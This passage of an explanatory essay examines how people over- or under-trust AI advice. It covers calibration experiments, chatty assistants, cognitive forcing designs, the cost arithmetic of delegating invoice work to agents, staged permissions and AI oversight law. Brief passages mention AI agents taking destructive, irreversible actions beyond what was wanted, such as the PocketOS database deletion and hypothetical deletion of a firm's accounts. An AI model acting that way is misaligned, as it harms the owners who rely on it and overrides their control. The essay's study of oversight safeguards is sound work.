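*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. In the study, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then scored how well the models' confidence and the readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same scale as the pneumonia project, where guessing scores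 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and people used to better answers would have guessed too high. But that doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

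In a second experiment, 179 people read a model's answers, which were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure and came with explanations of different lengths. Readers were less confident in answers worded as unsure. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. To simulate a model that reported its confidence honestly, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Readers then judged more accurately both how often the answers were right and which ones were right.

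However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

Explanations can mislead people, but they can also help them judge an AI's advice. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation contained signs that the advice might be poor.

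A model could also withhold its doubtful answers, but it would lose many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time. To get the error rate down to 5 percent, it has to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 37 right, 2 wrong and 61 unanswered. This is because a model's confidence may match its overall accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If this model attached "75 percent sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to check.

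### Chat but verify

An AI's conversational style can also make its mistakes harder to notice. In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant each sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant replied with false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Penn State's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less inclined to think of a more conversational assistant as a mere machine that can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

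The experiment also varied whether participants saw a warning or could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, others could choose whether to click it, and the rest had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

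People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking itself lowers trust. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. It is unclear how the button would affect trust in true answers, or whether people would still read the result of the check after using the button many times.

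### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people. For each meal they saw in a photograph, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave advice, but it missed the right ingredient on a quarter of the meals.

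Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs. One made them decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their minds, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
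| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people follow wrong advice less often, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67 percent of those cases, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. Whether this is a good trade depends on which mistakes do more harm. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

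Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised that group's success on the whole task from 2 to 11 percent but made no reliable difference for other participants.

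Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such designs made people rely on the machine more. It also notes "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

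AI agents often ask users to approve a plan, so it is especially relevant to test cognitive forcing on plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

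People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who imagined changes in answer to what-if questions accepted the most. But neither group differed reliably from people who had no questions to answer. When a further analysis adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group came last in accuracy, which contradicts the raw ranking. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an AI company that chose by user feedback would pick the version whose users accepted the most faulty drafts.

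Making the advice easier to check may work better than making people think harder. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found in five studies with 731 participants that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A list of the files an agent is about to delete meets this condition because the owner can read it in seconds, but a page of reasoning about why the deletion is safe probably doesn't.

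### When delegation pays

Calibrated trust tells people how often a machine will be wrong, but they also need to know how much its errors cost. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $4 to process an invoice, and the clerk gets 1 in 100 wrong. An AI agent charges 10 cents and gets 3 in 100 wrong. The firm can also pay a reviewer $1.50 per invoice to check the agent's work. The average cost of each arrangement is:

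cost per invoice = cost of handling + error rate × cost of an error

| | Handling | Errors left | Cost per invoice if an error costs $50 | Cost per invoice if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $4.00 | 1% | $4.50 | $14.00 |
| AI alone | $0.10 | 3% | $1.60 | $30.10 |
| AI and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors | $1.60 | 0.6% | $1.90 | $7.60 |
| AI and a reviewer who catches 20% of errors | $1.60 | 2.4% | $2.80 | $25.60 |

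When an error costs $50, the firm should let the AI work alone, even though it makes three times as many mistakes as the clerk, because paying someone to check its work would cost more than it saved. When an error costs $1,000, the AI with a careful reviewer is the best arrangement, but the AI with a bored reviewer is much worse than the clerk. The reviewer has to catch about 59 percent of the AI's errors for the firm to do better than with the clerk. Without a reviewer, the AI is cheaper than the clerk if an error costs less than $195, which is the $3.90 saved on handling divided by the 2 extra errors per 100.

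Bad calibration also costs money in this example. If each error costs $1,000, a manager who thinks the AI is as accurate as the clerk will expect it to cost $10.10 per invoice. The manager will give the AI the work and lose $16.10 on every invoice, which is misuse. A manager who thinks the AI gets 10 in 100 invoices wrong will keep the clerk even if each error costs $50, and pay $2.90 too much per invoice, which is disuse.

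Averages can hide a rare disaster. If the agent also had a 1 in 100,000 chance per invoice of deleting the firm's accounts, at a loss of $2 million, that would add $20 to the average cost of an invoice, which is more than the clerk's cost in either column. The firm could process invoices for years without discovering the risk. Taking away the agent's permission to delete accounts would remove this cost without affecting its work on invoices.

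### Granting control in steps

Whoever gives the agent control can take several precautions before relying on anyone to stay alert. The evidence for these precautions comes more from past failures and arithmetic than from controlled experiments.

The firm can start by testing the agent on the invoices it will really get, including odd ones such as duplicates, invoices in foreign currencies and invoices from a supplier who has changed banks. A general benchmark is a poor measure of how the agent handles these. Someone who understands the work has to supply the correct answers for the test, which takes time. The test set also needs cases missing from the firm's records, as asthma patients who were sent home were missing from the records in the pneumonia example.

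The firm can then let the agent act only under set conditions, such as on invoices under $200 from known suppliers. Waymo similarly kept its cars away from places where floods were likely. If 30 percent of invoices don't meet the conditions and each error costs $50, the firm gives up $2.90 on each invoice it sends to the clerk instead, or 87 cents averaged over all invoices.

An agent can be required to get a person's confirmation before it does anything that can't be undone, such as sending a payment abroad or deleting the only copy of a file. PocketOS might have kept its database if the deletion command had needed a person's approval. But the forcing experiments suggest that people will approve many bad requests, and alert fatigue will make this worse if the requests are frequent. If an agent takes 200 actions a day, its owner can properly check the two that are irreversible, but will probably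 start approving requests without reading them if asked about all 200. Keeping backups that the agent can't access is often even better than requiring confirmation.

Finally, the firm can widen the agent's authority as its record grows, though a clean record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If the agent has a chance p of making a serious error on each invoice, its chance of processing n invoices without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 3/n. After 3,000 clean invoices, the firm can be fairly confident that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 invoices, but not that they happen less than once in 10,000. It would need about 300,000 clean invoices to be as confident that the chance of losing the accounts is below 1 in 100,000, so it should deal with that danger by limiting the agent's permissions instead of waiting for evidence.

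The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the agent stays the same. A new model or a new type of invoice makes the old record less informative, as happened with Waymo, whose school bus fault appeared after a software update. An owner who widens the agent's authority step by step gives up some savings in the meantime. At $2.90 an invoice, holding back 3,000 invoices that the agent could have handled safely would cost the firm $8,700.

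A firm can also avoid giving the agent a human name or a chatty manner, which takes almost no effort. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, presenting the AI as a "black box" reduced over-adoption.

### Rules on oversight and humanlike AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance on AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

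These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

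Article 14 isn't yet in force for these systems, so there is no evidence of how well it works. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's study had no effect by itself, which gives some reason to doubt that awareness alone will help much. The requirements to understand the system and be able to stop it are more promising, but they still depend on someone paying attention. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

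The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. If each person missed 20 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 percent would get past both. In practice the benefit is likely to be smaller, because both people may well miss the same false matches. The second check also doubles the work.

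China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, directly regulate humanlike behavior in AI. According to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behavior or provoke extreme emotional reactions. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

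Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that had grown more prominent before the measures took effect. The measures are therefore meant mainly for people who come to believe that a machine cares about them. An agent that processes invoices or manages a database offers no continuous emotional interaction, so the measures probably wouldn't cover it, however much its owner overestimates what it understands.
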